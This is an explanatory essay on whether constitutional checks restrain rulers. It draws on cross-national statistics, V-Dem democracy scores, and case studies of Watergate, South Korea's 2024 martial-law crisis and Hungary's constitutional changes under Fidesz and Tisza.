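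After adjusting for income, latitude and ethnic divisions, a country with full judicial independence scored 1.9 points higher on a five-point index of property rights than one with none. It also required about six fewer steps to start a business and scored 3.8 points higher on a ten-point democracy index. Constitutional review was strongly associated with political freedom but had little association with most of the economic measures. A country with the American level of review scored about 3 points higher on the democracy index than one with Vietnam's level.

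These measures describe constitutions on paper, which Madison dismissed as "parchment barriers" when nothing else supported them. The strong results suggest either that written rules matter more than he thought or that countries with good written rules also have other advantages.

One such advantage could be the legal system a country inherited, often from a colonial power. Former British colonies tend to have both independent judges and lighter business regulation. When La Porta and colleagues also adjusted for the origin of each country's commercial law, the link between judicial independence and property rights remained, but the link with democracy was no longer distinguishable from zero. Part of the original link with democracy may have come from communist dictatorships, which have neither independent judges nor free elections. The independence score also partly measures the British legal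 tradition, because it gives credit for treating past rulings as law.

Freedom might lead countries to adopt independent courts, rather than the reverse. To check this, La Porta and colleagues repeated the analysis for 44 countries that had not changed their constitutions since 1980, and the main results held. This rules out recent reforms as the cause, but not older differences between the countries.

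Life tenure and direct election both free judges from needing politicians' support to keep their jobs. States that appoint judges typically do so for limited terms, so those judges may still need that support. This may explain the apparent conflict between the findings on tenure and those from the American states, where elected judges did better than appointed ones. Unlike judges with life tenure, elected judges have to worry about public opinion, which helps against a corrupt governor but could be harmful when an unpopular minority needs protection.

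### Presidents who control the other branches

For decades, many scholars of Latin America worried that checks on presidents were too strong. A president and a legislature from opposing parties could block each other for years, and because both served fixed terms, neither could lawfully remove the other. Such a deadlock might tempt the army to intervene.

In 18 Latin American countries from 1925 to 2016, presidential hegemony, meaning a president's ability to control both the legislature and the courts, was a major predictor of the collapse of democracy. A democracy counted as having collapsed when it seriously violated any of four requirements: free elections, votes for nearly all adults, civil liberties, and an elected government that the military did not control. Strong constitutional powers for the president seemed to lower the risk of collapse directly, perhaps by making it easier to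 govern, but to raise it indirectly by helping presidents gain control of the other branches.

The biggest difficulty in interpreting this is that a president's popularity may explain both control of the legislature and the collapse of democracy. Suppose there are 100 presidents, half of them popular. Forty of the 50 popular presidents win control of the legislature, but only ten of the 50 unpopular ones do. Half of the popular presidents then damage democracy, because judges, journalists and officials are afraid to oppose them, but only a tenth of the unpopular ones do. These chances are the same whether or not a president controls the legislature.

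Of the 50 presidents who control the legislature, 21 will damage democracy (20 popular and one unpopular), compared with nine of the 50 who don't (five popular and four unpopular). A researcher who didn't measure popularity would find rates of 42% and 18%, and might wrongly conclude that controlling the legislature had more than doubled the risk.

Causation can also run in reverse. A president who has already silenced newspapers or packed the electoral court will find it easier to win a legislative majority. The majority then appears in the data just before democracy collapses, even though the collapse began before the majority was won. Corrales's *Democratic Backsliding, Tax Shortfalls, and Information Deficits* describes a similar loop in Latin America, where ineffective government and growing presidential power reinforce each other.

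One way to address the circular causation is to use a cause of presidential control that no modern president could have influenced. For the Latin American comparison, researchers counted the years from 1825 to 1924 in which each country had an effective legislature. The link between presidential hegemony and collapse remained. However, a country with a working legislature in 1900 probably had other advantages, such as older parties and a habit of settling disputes peacefully. This method would attribute any protection from those advantages to weaker presidential control.

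Popularity probably matters. Parker and Dull found that Congress investigates popular presidents less. In Gultasli's *Prof. Corrales*, an interview, Corrales suggests that excessive popularity may make a democracy vulnerable. Pérez-Liñán, in *Democracia, Radicalización, y Agencia Política en América Latina*, considers how radical governments weaken political competition during fast economic growth, when voters are also likely to be pleased with them.

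A popular president can still lose to a court. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia was very popular, and his allies in Congress approved a referendum that would have let him seek a third consecutive term. The Constitutional Court struck it down in February 2010, and he left office that August. Courts in several other Latin American countries have also overruled presidents who tried to stay in power indefinitely, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *The Rule of Law in Latin America*.

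Colombia's outcome may have depended on more than its judges. Gamboa's *Resisting Backsliding* compares Uribe with Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and argues that the opposition's goals and strategies largely determined whether each president could erode democracy. On this view, even a weak opposition can defeat a strong president. A comparison of who controls which institutions would miss what people outside government choose to do.

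### How experts score legislatures and courts

Seat counts show which party controls a legislature but not whether its members restrain the executive. Researchers therefore often use scores from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that asks experts on each country to rate its institutions. For example, it asks them whether the legislature would investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive.

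V-Dem typically has five or more experts answer each question independently. A statistical model combines their ratings, adjusting for how strict each expert is, and produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty. V-Dem then combines related questions into indices from 0 to 1. Its index of liberal democracy covers elections, civil liberties, and legislative and judicial constraints on the executive.

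The American scores fell sharply in Trump's first year back in office. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these figures:

| United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Liberal democracy index | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Both constraint scores were the lowest in more than a century. The decline fits the argument that checks fail when a cohesive party controls both the presidency and Congress. Unified government alone can't explain it, because one party has controlled the presidency and both chambers many times in the past century. The courts' score fell less, which matches the previous year, when district judges kept blocking Trump's policies while Congress did little.

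The name "legislative constraints" is slightly misleading. Nord and colleagues illustrate the decline with two questions scored from 0 to 4. The score for whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, and the score for "executive oversight" fell from 3.2 to 1.4. V-Dem describes the second as oversight by bodies other than the legislature, although Nord and colleagues present both as measures of Congress. Trump fired the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies in 2025, so some of the fall in the oversight score probably reflects the loss of these internal watchdogs.

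Experts could also be biased. Averaging five ratings reduces the effect of one person's mistake, but not of a mistake all five make because they read the same alarming news or dislike the same president. More objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, show much less decline worldwide than expert ratings do, which is why the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that experts may have become more pessimistic. But those signs can miss early damage, since a ruler can weaken the courts for years before it shows in election results.

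The American scores offer a limited check for bias. If experts had marked everything down out of hostility to Trump, the score for freedom of association should have fallen steeply, but it slipped only from 0.94 to 0.91. Experts rate the quality of elections only in election years, so the lack of change in those scores is not evidence either way. The Pew Research Center notes that two other evaluations also recorded a decline in American democracy in 2025. Their agreement supports the finding only to the extent that the evaluations rely on different people and evidence.

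V-Dem's leaders disagree about how to present the results. In a commentary in the *Democracy Report*, four of its five principal investigators defend the data but call some of the report's conclusions overstated, including its account of global decline. They point out that liberal democracy scores changed by a statistically significant amount in only four of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025. They don't dispute the American decline, which they call the year's big story. V-Dem's range for the American liberal democracy score in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, well below the 2024 estimate of 0.75.

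### Whether checks stop a decline once it has begun

Haggard and Kaufman (2021) observe in *Backsliding* that attacks on democracy increasingly come from elected governments rather than coups. Legislatures and courts are therefore well placed to stop these attacks, since an elected ruler usually needs laws and favourable rulings.

About 70% of recent declines in democracy have eventually reversed, according to Nord and colleagues. They summarise research from 2025 that compares legislative constraints, judicial constraints and fair elections to brakes, and public resistance to an engine. The constraints and elections slow the ruler down, while a united opposition, independent media and peaceful mass protest produce the recovery. Most reversals happen around the end of the ruler's first term, before the ruler has had time to dismantle much.

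The individual cases suggest that voters usually end a democratic decline. The *Democracy Report* lists five current recoveries in which the decline stopped before democracy broke down. In four of them (Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala and Poland), the turning point was an election that the opposition won. The fifth, Lesotho, recovered after a series of reforms. These cases support Madison's view that voters are the primary control on government. Courts and legislatures may still have been essential, because a ruler who controlled both could have prevented a fair election.

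Part of the statistical association between checks and democracy comes from how the scores are constructed. V-Dem's liberal democracy index includes legislative and judicial constraints, so a country's score falls by definition when these weaken. Nord and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using a narrower electoral index to decide when a decline begins. But the same experts may still supply both sets of ratings, and an expert alarmed about the courts may also rate press freedom more harshly.

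Strong checks don't always help. Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the party that won the 2023 election and removed prime ministers in 2024 and 2025. In Peru the danger has come more from the legislature, which removed three presidents between 2020 and 2025, than from the president. Madison feared this danger most in a republic, but an index of constraints on the executive doesn't capture it, because a country whose legislature dominates the president scores well.

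### Parliamentary systems

Checking does not appear to require a separately elected executive, since some parliamentary countries are governed well without one. Their legislatures choose the prime minister and can dismiss the government, so the same majority nearly always controls both branches, which by American definitions is something close to permanent unified government. Yet Denmark, Sweden and Norway, all parliamentary, had the three highest scores for liberal democracy in 2025. Alt and Lassen also cite research that found more corruption in presidential countries than in parliamentary ones.

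Rivalry inside the majority is one substitute for separate branches. Danish governments have usually lacked a majority, so they depend on parties that compete with them at the next election. A partner party owes its seats to its own voters and can bring down the government by withdrawing support. It also has a reason to expose a scandal before voters blame it too. The party therefore has the means and motives that Madison wanted each branch to have. The arrangement can fail as the theoretical models predict, because partners who share ministries and budgets may prefer to share the benefits quietly.

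Another substitute is a right that a minority can use without the majority's consent, such as the German opposition's right to an inquiry. France, which has a directly elected president as well as a prime minister, gives the minority a stronger tool. La Porta and colleagues explain that 60 members of either chamber can send a bill to the Constitutional Council before it becomes law. One body doesn't need both the motive and the power to block a bill, because the opposition has the motive and the council has the power. This would work less well if the government's allies filled the council.

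But courts aren't always necessary. La Porta and colleagues recorded no constitutional review of laws in Finland or the United Kingdom, two long-standing democracies. British governments also usually have a single-party majority, so they face even fewer formal obstacles. But a British prime minister's own party can remove him and remain in power. In 2022 dozens of Conservative ministers and aides resigned to force out Boris Johnson, and another Conservative replaced him. In Lesotho, Prime Minister Thomas Thabane's own party also made him resign.

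This changes the incentives that Levinson and Pildes described. Members of Congress who turn against their own president risk damaging their party for years, because removal takes a two-thirds Senate vote and most presidents serve out their term anyway. Members of a parliament can replace an embarrassing leader within weeks and may improve their chances at the next election. Party loyalty can therefore be a reason to check a leader the party can survive without. It offers little protection when the leader is popular or the whole party benefits from the abuse.

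The Nordic countries may also be well governed for reasons unrelated to their constitutions. They are rich, and their citizens are unusually likely to trust one another. Within the United States, where every state has a separately elected governor, Alt and Lassen found that a state with 10 percentage points more residents of Scandinavian ancestry scored about 0.4 points lower on corruption. Coalition partners can't explain this difference, because those residents live under American institutions. The difference may partly reflect other features of the northern states where many Scandinavians settled, but it is a reason not to credit parliamentary government with all of Denmark's success.

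Parliamentary government hasn't always prevented democratic decline. Nord and colleagues include Hungary and India among the most prominent cases in the past 25 years, and they added Italy and the United Kingdom to their list of declining democracies in 2025. Hungary's governing party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, enough to change the constitution without a partner's consent.

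## Three crises in detail: Watergate, South Korea and Hungary

Crises can help explain why a particular official resisted a ruler or gave way, which statistics can't show. They force officials to act on the record, often within days, which makes it easier to see who could have stopped the ruler, who wanted to, and how the ruler's own party voted. Richard Nixon in the United States and Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea faced legislatures run by their opponents, while Viktor Orbán's party in Hungary held more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament.

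### Watergate

On 17 June 1972 police caught five men breaking into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building in Washington. They were working for Nixon's re-election campaign, and within days the White House began to cover up the connection.

Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress, so they had the power to investigate and a partisan motive to use it, but at first this wasn't enough. In October 1972, a month before the presidential election, the Democrat Wright Patman asked the House Banking Committee, which he chaired, for power to subpoena witnesses about the money behind the break-in. The committee refused by 20 votes to 15 because six Democrats joined the Republicans.

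Nixon won 49 states in November 1972, but Democrats kept Congress. In February 1973 the Senate voted 77 to 0 to set up an investigating committee of four Democrats and three Republicans. Republicans were less willing to investigate than that vote suggests. They had first tried to get half the seats and to extend the inquiry to earlier elections, but the Democratic majority voted down both proposals.

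Republicans on the committee's staff still made its most important discovery. In July 1973 one of their lawyers, Donald Sanders, asked a former White House aide whether Nixon recorded his conversations, and the aide said he did. Fred Thompson, the chief Republican lawyer, then asked the aide again on television. Thompson later admitted that he had tried to protect Nixon that same week by warning the White House beforehand that the committee knew about the tapes.

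The Senate had also used its power over appointments. Before confirming Elliot Richardson as attorney general in May 1973, senators made him promise to appoint an independent prosecutor. Richardson chose Archibald Cox, who went to court for the tapes. On 20 October Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. Both men who refused were Republicans who owed their jobs to Nixon, so their refusal could not have been predicted from their party or their dependence on him.

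Their refusal didn't save Cox, but the public reaction to his dismissal limited what Nixon could do next. Hundreds of thousands of telegrams reached Washington, and House members introduced resolutions to impeach the president, or charge him before the Senate. Within days Nixon agreed to hand over the first tapes. He also accepted a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, and promised not to dismiss him unless congressional leaders agreed.

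Jaworski asked for more tapes, Nixon refused, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. On 24 July 1974 the justices ruled eight to none against Nixon. He had appointed three of the eight, including Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion. A fourth appointee, William Rehnquist, had worked in Nixon's Justice Department and took no part. The Court accepted that presidents may keep conversations confidential, but held that this privilege had to give way when a criminal trial needed the evidence. Nixon's side had hinted that he might obey only a "definitive" decision, and the unanimous vote made it hard for him to deny that this one was definitive.

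That evening the House Judiciary Committee, with 21 Democrats and 17 Republicans, began its televised debate on impeachment. It voted on five charges over the next week.

| Charge | Committee vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction of justice | 27–11 | 6 |
| Abuse of power | 28–10 | 7 |
| Defying Congress's subpoenas | 21–17 | 2 |
| Hiding the bombing of Cambodia from Congress | 12–26 | 0 |
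| Tax fraud and improper gains | 12–26 | 0 |

The Republicans who broke with Nixon did so mainly over crimes and the misuse of agencies against citizens, although under Madison's theory we would expect members to fight hardest for the powers of Congress. The subpoena and Cambodia charges concerned those powers most directly, and they drew two Republican votes between them. Nine Democrats also voted against the Cambodia charge. Members had other reasons to hesitate over these charges, since some congressional leaders had known about the bombing and the courts could settle a dispute over subpoenas.

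On 5 August Nixon released a tape of a conversation six days after the break-in, in which he had approved a plan to have the CIA ask the FBI to stop investigating. After its release, all ten Republicans who had voted against every charge announced that they would vote to impeach him for obstruction. Two days later the Republican leaders of the Senate and House, Hugh Scott and John Rhodes, visited Nixon with Senator Barry Goldwater. They told him he could count on perhaps 15 senators, when he needed 34 to avoid removal. He announced his resignation the next day.

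Those Republicans turned against Nixon before many of their voters did. Only about a quarter of Americans still approved of him, but about half of Republicans did. The November results don't clearly show how the members' votes on the charges affected their chances of reelection. Four of the ten who had opposed every charge lost their seats, including Wiley Mayne of Iowa. So did Harold Froehlich of Wisconsin, who had supported two of the charges, in a year when Republicans lost nearly 50 House seats overall.

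The last tape changed more minds than anything else, but it reached the public through the actions of many people. Senators had demanded a prosecutor, a Republican lawyer had asked about recordings, and the public's anger had protected Cox's successor. The Supreme Court, including justices Nixon had appointed, then ordered the tapes' release. Divided government mattered most at the start, when it put the president's opponents in charge of committees and confirmation hearings.

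### The night of 3 December 2024 in Seoul

South Korea elects its president and its single-chamber National Assembly separately. In April 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol's People Power Party won only 108 of the Assembly's 300 seats. The opposition, led by the Democratic Party, cut his budget, moved to impeach prosecutors and pressed for an investigation of his wife. Scholars of Latin America had worried about this kind of deadlock.

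At 10:27 p.m. on 3 December, Yoon declared martial law on television. The army's decree banned political activity, including that of the Assembly. But South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members ask him to. The opposition had 192 seats and needed 151 votes, so it could force him to lift martial law without votes from his own party if enough of its members could get into the building.

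The cabinet had the first opportunity to object, since the constitution requires a president to consult it before declaring martial law. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that Yoon called 11 members to his office, and that several later testified that he had told them of his decision instead of asking for their views. Nine others received a summons too late or not at all. The ministers owed their jobs to Yoon, and a president doesn't have to follow the cabinet's advice.

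Police closed the Assembly's gates and special forces flew in by helicopter. Members climbed over the fence, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, who broadcast his climb live. Thousands of people gathered outside, and some blocked military vehicles or helped members over the fence. Inside, staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers.

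The soldiers could have ended this quickly by force. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, the special forces commander, testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag members out before enough of them had assembled. Kwak didn't carry out the order. Earlier administrations had refused three times to promote him to lieutenant general before Yoon's did, so Yoon might have expected his gratitude. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the capital's defence command testified that he too had been ordered to remove members, and that he had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of the river. Another officer held up the helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what the flight was for.

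Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove Assembly members, and officers facing prosecution had reason to stress their own reluctance. But the Constitutional Court later accepted that he had given the order. It also said the Assembly was able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present voted to lift martial law, and Yoon's cabinet complied at about 4:30. If 40 fewer members had reached the chamber, the vote would have failed. Eighteen of the 190 belonged to Yoon's party, most of them allies of its leader, Han Dong-hoon, who had condemned the declaration within an hour. They were the kind of internal faction that Elinson describes.

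The other 90 members of the party did not vote, although soldiers had entered their own legislature. Some couldn't get in, and dozens were at the party's headquarters, where its floor leader, Choo Kyung-ho, had called them after changing the meeting place several times. Special prosecutors later charged him with obstructing the vote, which he denied. Because of this confusion, we can say only that at least 18 of Yoon's co-partisans opposed martial law. Eighteen is still a small share of the party, given that the decree threatened every member's job.

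### Two votes on impeaching Yoon

Impeachment needed 200 votes, eight more than the opposition had. On 7 December all but three members of Yoon's party refused to vote on the motion. Only 195 members took part, so the Assembly never counted the ballots.

Impeachment votes in the Assembly are secret, which ought to protect members who want to break with their party. Yoon's party removed that protection by walking out, because everyone could see who had stayed behind. An earlier secret ballot in the same sitting, on whether to override Yoon's veto of a special investigation of his wife, shows how much this mattered. Members of his party took part, and the override won 198 votes, so at least six of them must have supported it against their leaders' wishes.

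Many of the party's members also remembered 2016, when dozens of conservatives helped impeach their own president, Park Geun-hye. The party then split and lost the presidency. Members had much stronger partisan reasons to oppose impeaching Yoon than to keep martial law in place. Lifting it had done their party little harm, but removing him would probably hand power to Lee Jae-myung, whom they detested.

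Over the following week, huge crowds demonstrated outside the Assembly and Yoon's approval fell to 11% in a Gallup Korea poll. On 12 December he gave a speech defending martial law, undercutting colleagues who had hoped he would agree to an orderly exit. Han now called for impeachment. Their party still officially opposed it but this time let its members attend the vote. On 14 December the motion passed by 204 votes to 85, with 11 members abstaining or casting invalid ballots. At least 12 members of Yoon's party had therefore voted to impeach him.

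Han's part in this hurt him within his party. He lost the leadership within days, and when party members chose a presidential candidate the following May, he lost 57% to 43% to Kim Moon-soo, who had opposed impeachment. In June the wider electorate chose Lee over Kim. A politician in Han's position has to win over the party's members before he can benefit from other voters' approval.

The Constitutional Court now had to decide whether to remove Yoon, which required six votes. Three of its nine seats were vacant, so a single vote against removal would have kept him in office. The Assembly had chosen three new judges, but Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, who had become acting president, refused to appoint them. The Assembly then impeached Han too, though the Court later overturned his impeachment. Han's replacement appointed two of the three judges.

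On 4 April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove Yoon, including one he had chosen himself and another nominated by his party. Yoon's excuse for sending in the army had been the opposition's repeated use of lawful checks. The judges acknowledged that those checks had obstructed his government, but held that he should have responded by political means.

Courts had more trouble making Yoon obey while he was still in office. In January 2025 his security service physically blocked investigators who came with a warrant to arrest him, and the investigators succeeded only on their second attempt. Kim reports that the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in July 2026 for this obstruction, for bypassing the cabinet and for falsifying the proclamation of martial law. At the time, Yoon was also appealing a life sentence that a lower court had given him for rebellion.

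### How Fidesz filled Hungary's offices

Orbán did not need soldiers, because two-thirds of the members of Hungary's single-chamber parliament can change the constitution. In April 2010 his party, Fidesz, and a small ally won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, under an electoral system that favours the largest party.

Fidesz first changed the rules for choosing judges of the Constitutional Court. Previously, a committee with one member from each party in parliament had to nominate them, so a government needed some support from its opponents. Fidesz gave committee seats to parties in proportion to their strength in parliament, which let it nominate judges on its own. When the Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay in October 2010, parliament responded by taking away most of the Court's power to review taxes and budgets. It then enlarged the Court from 11 judges to 15.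 By 2013, judges chosen by the Fidesz majority outnumbered the rest.

In April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution by 262 votes to 44. No opposition party voted for it, and two boycotted the process. The new constitution let Fidesz replace officials mid-term. András Baka had served 17 years on the European Court of Human Rights before parliament elected him president of Hungary's Supreme Court in 2009. He criticised the government's plans for the judiciary, and the transition to the new constitution cut short his six-year term at the end of 2011. As Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026) recounts, the European Court of Human Rights later held that Hungary had removed him unlawfully because of his criticism. The transition also ended the data protection commissioner's term early.

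Fidesz also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges to 62, which forced out many of the most senior ones. The European Union's top court found this unlawful in 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) notes that in 2013 Fidesz abolished the age limit for the Constitutional Court so that five judges it preferred could stay.

Outside the courts, parliament appointed former Fidesz politicians as chief prosecutor, for nine years, and head of the State Audit Office, for 12. It also filled the media regulator with Fidesz nominees for nine-year terms. The government couldn't cut these terms short, so on paper the officials had the independence that Madison recommended. But when one party has filled all the offices, its appointees have no reason to restrain its government, and secure tenure protects them from the next one.

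Hungary kept its Constitutional Court, prosecutors and auditors, and nearly all of them kept substantial powers, but they were no longer led by people who would use those powers against Orbán. The change is hard to see in any single vote, because each step followed the procedure in force at the time. Fidesz members of parliament had little reason to object, since Orbán controlled their nominations and led the party to four consecutive victories.

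The period from 2015 to 2018 helps to show how much the two-thirds majority mattered, because even a small rival with much the same views could block Orbán while he needed its votes. Fidesz lost that majority in by-elections in early 2015. In November 2016 Orbán proposed a constitutional amendment to stop the European Union from settling refugees in Hungary. It fell two votes short of the 133 required because the far-right Jobbik party withheld its support, even though it also opposed settling refugees. Fidesz regained its two-thirds majority in 2018 and passed a similar amendment within months.

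The remaining checks came largely from abroad and worked slowly. European judges could award Baka compensation, but he did not get his post back. From 2022 the European Union withheld billions of euros from Hungary over corruption and the independence of its courts, which gave the government a reason to make some concessions.

The challenge that finally removed Fidesz from power began in February 2024, when news broke that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man who helped cover up child abuse at a children's home. Ágoston (2026), in *Megszavazta az Országgyűlés, Baka András Magyarország új köztársasági elnöke*, credits a lawyer, Botond Fülöp, with setting off the scandal. Novák resigned, and parliament replaced her with Tamás Sulyok, then president of the Constitutional Court. Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider whose former wife had countersigned the pardon as justice minister, broke with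 the party and built up a rival party, Tisza.

By December 2025, Tisza led Fidesz by about 10 points in the polls. That month, according to DW, parliament voted 134 to 49 for a constitutional change that strengthened Sulyok's position as president. The presidency is largely ceremonial, but the president can veto laws or refer them to the Constitutional Court. Fidesz came to value this check again when it was about to lose power.

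### What the parliament elected in 2026 has done

On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 53% of the vote and 141 of 199 seats. The electoral system gave it a larger share of seats than of votes, as it had done for Fidesz, and Magyar became prime minister with a two-thirds majority of his own. Voters had restored competition between parties, but the new government could change the constitution without anyone else's consent.

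It used this power quickly. A June amendment limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past service. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) notes that this bars Orbán, who had served for 20 years. Magyar also demanded that Sulyok resign. Impeaching him would have meant going through the Constitutional Court, whose judges the Fidesz majority had elected, so the government decided to end his term by constitutional amendment instead.

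In June, Sulyok asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could remove him by amending the constitution. Seven of its 15 judges asked to withdraw because of a conflict of interest, and the Court's president took the case off the agenda. On 13 July parliament passed the amendment, the constitution's seventeenth, by 139 votes to six. Kiss and Konya (2026), in *Hungarian parliament removes President Tamás Sulyok from office*, report that 54 members took no part. Fidesz boycotted the session, calling the amendment an "unprecedented attack on democracy", according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). Nine Tisza members could have defeated the amendment by withholding their votes.

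Sulyok signed the amendment within a week. He had little choice, because since 2013 the constitution had allowed a president to challenge an amendment only on procedural grounds. Fidesz had introduced that rule to protect its own amendments.

Verfassungsblog defends the removal as an exceptional step towards restoring the rule of law, largely on the ground that Sulyok was partial. In 2025 he had signed a Fidesz amendment without comment, although it let ministers suspend the citizenship of some dual nationals and helped the government to ban Budapest Pride. This is good evidence that Sulyok didn't check Fidesz, but not that he would have failed to check Tisza. On Levinson and Pildes's reasoning, a president loyal to Fidesz was the senior official most likely to use his powers against a Tisza government. He might also have used them to protect Fidesz's appointees from any reform, and Madison's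 theory provides no way to distinguish that from useful resistance.

The same amendment restored a retirement age of 70 for the Constitutional Court. This removed four judges in September, according to *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. One was the Court's president, Péter Polt, who had been Orbán's chief prosecutor. Fidesz complains that five judges were removed. Human Rights Watch compared the change to Fidesz's own use of retirement ages and criticised the government for giving the public only five days to comment on the draft. Tisza had already begun filling seats on the Court in July, through a procedure that Šaravanja's *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke* (2026) describes as accelerated.

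Some of the other provisions reduce the majority's power. The Constitutional Court regained its right to review taxes and budgets, and its judges now elect their own president. Judges also nominate the candidates for head of the supreme court and can start a procedure to recall the person appointed. Parliament shortened the list of subjects on which laws need a two-thirds vote. Fidesz had used such laws to restrict later governments. With the shorter list, a future government with an ordinary majority will be able to undo more of what Tisza does.

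Other provisions help the new majority. Parliament abolished the three-member Fiscal Council's veto over the budget. That veto threatened Tisza, because a president can dissolve a parliament that fails to pass a budget by the end of March, but it was also a check on the majority. Anyone who has served 12 years in parliament or won election three times can no longer stand for election. Tisza had no seats before April 2026, so this limit will mainly affect its opponents at the next election.

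The amendment also gave constitutional status to a new office that will have the powers of a prosecutor and recover misused public money. Parliament elects the office's leaders to six-year terms by a two-thirds vote. Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026) reports that Fidesz likens the office to the communist secret police and says people have too few ways to appeal against its measures. Much of the office's early work will concern the Orbán years, when Fidesz controlled the state, so its independence will be easier to judge once somebody accuses a Tisza minister.

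In August parliament elected András Baka, the judge whom Fidesz had removed in 2011, as president by 140 votes to six. He was Tisza's candidate and ran unopposed. Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026) reports that he promised to safeguard checks and balances. His removal gave him a personal reason to care about secure tenure, but he doesn't have it as president. His term ends after five years or when a new constitution takes effect, whichever comes first, and Tisza, the party he may need to resist, can adopt that constitution alone.

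In early December 2026, the government published its plan for drafting the constitution. Gábor (2026), in *Így készül az új alkotmány*, describes a 40-member body that would include opposition parties, civic groups and universities. The political scientist Gábor Török sees self-restraint in the plan but notes that the body can't make decisions and that the government will write the final text. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, is also due to give a non-binding opinion on Sulyok's removal and the drafting of the constitution. The opinion can still embarrass the government. Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, expects the Commission to adopt it at its meeting on 11 and 12 December.

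Tisza has so far given the opposition more chance to be heard than Fidesz did in 2011, but it has not required itself to win any votes from outside the party.

### What the three crises have in common

In each country, the outcome depended on how far the ruler's opponents were from the number of votes they needed.

| Decision | Votes needed | Seats held by opponents | Co-partisans needed | Co-partisans who broke ranks |
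|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing Nixon | 67 of 100 senators | 57 | About 10 | About 25 expected |
| Lifting martial law | 151 of 300 | 192 | 0 | 18 |
| Impeaching Yoon, 7 December | 200 of 300 | 192 | 8 | 3 |
| Impeaching Yoon, 14 December | 200 of 300 | 192 | 8 | At least 12 |
| Blocking Hungary's 2011 constitution | 129 of 386 | 123 | 6 | Too few |

The numbers in the fourth column are small. Six more votes against Fidesz would have blocked its constitution, fewer than the number of members of Yoon's party who voted to impeach him. But members of a party do not decide independently. Most of the Republicans on the Judiciary Committee turned against Nixon together after the last tape, and the Koreans voted to impeach once public anger had grown and their own leader had called for it. A member who thinks the ruler will survive has much more to fear from defecting than one who thinks the ruler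 will fall. This helps explain why a party can look completely loyal one week and abandon its leader the next.

Nixon's and Yoon's opponents could also hold hearings, call votes and keep raising the issue until some members of the president's own party changed their minds. Hungary's opposition could speak in parliament, but Fidesz decided what came to a vote. Fidesz also dismantled the checks over several years, so its members never had to choose between the party and the constitution at a single moment, as members of Nixon's and Yoon's parties did.

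The checks depended on obedience as much as on votes. Nixon surrendered the tapes even though the Supreme Court had no means of seizing them. Yoon lifted martial law after the Assembly's vote, but he later used his guards to resist an arrest warrant. Mid-ranking officers, who are not a formal constitutional check, also helped to decide whether the Assembly could meet.

Case histories like these are a poor guide to how often checks succeed. People study Watergate because it ended with a president's resignation. The House has impeached three presidents, Andrew Johnson, Bill Clinton and, twice, Donald Trump, and the Senate acquitted them every time. In 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, seven of the 50 Republican senators voted to convict Trump, when conviction needed 17 of them. That trial gives much less reason than the events of August 1974 to expect members of a president's own party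 to check him.

It is also hard to say which cause was decisive. Nixon's fellow Republicans had a damning tape, an unpopular president and a coming election to consider, all in the same week, and they naturally stressed conscience when they explained their decisions later. At least two committees might have missed the tapes if a Republican lawyer hadn't asked about them. In Seoul, the special forces' helicopters arrived about 40 minutes late, and we can't know whether the Assembly's constitutional power would have been enough if they had arrived on time.

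## Experiments on voters and on paid inspectors

We can't rerun history to see whether Nixon would have resigned in August 1974 without the last tape, or how the night in Seoul would have ended if the helicopters had arrived on time. In an experiment, researchers can change one condition for people picked at random and compare them with everyone else. They can't do this to presidents and senators, but they have done it to voters and paid inspectors. Their results bear on two of Madison's conditions: that voters punish serious abuses even by their own party, and that checkers don't depend on the people they check for their jobs or salaries.

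### Choosing between invented candidates

More than 85% of Americans agree that democracy, whatever its problems, is better than any other form of government. Graham and Svolik (2020) argue in *Democracy in America?* that such answers reveal little about how people will vote, because agreeing requires no sacrifice. Voters who want to defend democracy at an election may have to help the party they dislike.

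In an experiment in August and September 2018, 1,691 American voters each made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The experiment randomly assigned each candidate's age, race, profession, party and position on one economic and one social issue. In some pairs, one candidate had also backed an undemocratic measure, such as prosecuting journalists or having the governor ignore court rulings by judges from the other party, while the rival had done something harmless, such as serving on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. Because everything else was random, a consistent loss of support had to come from the measure.

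The descriptions never called these measures undemocratic, but the vast majority of the same people had recognised them as undemocratic when rating a list of practices one to three weeks earlier. Ignorance therefore can't explain much of what followed.

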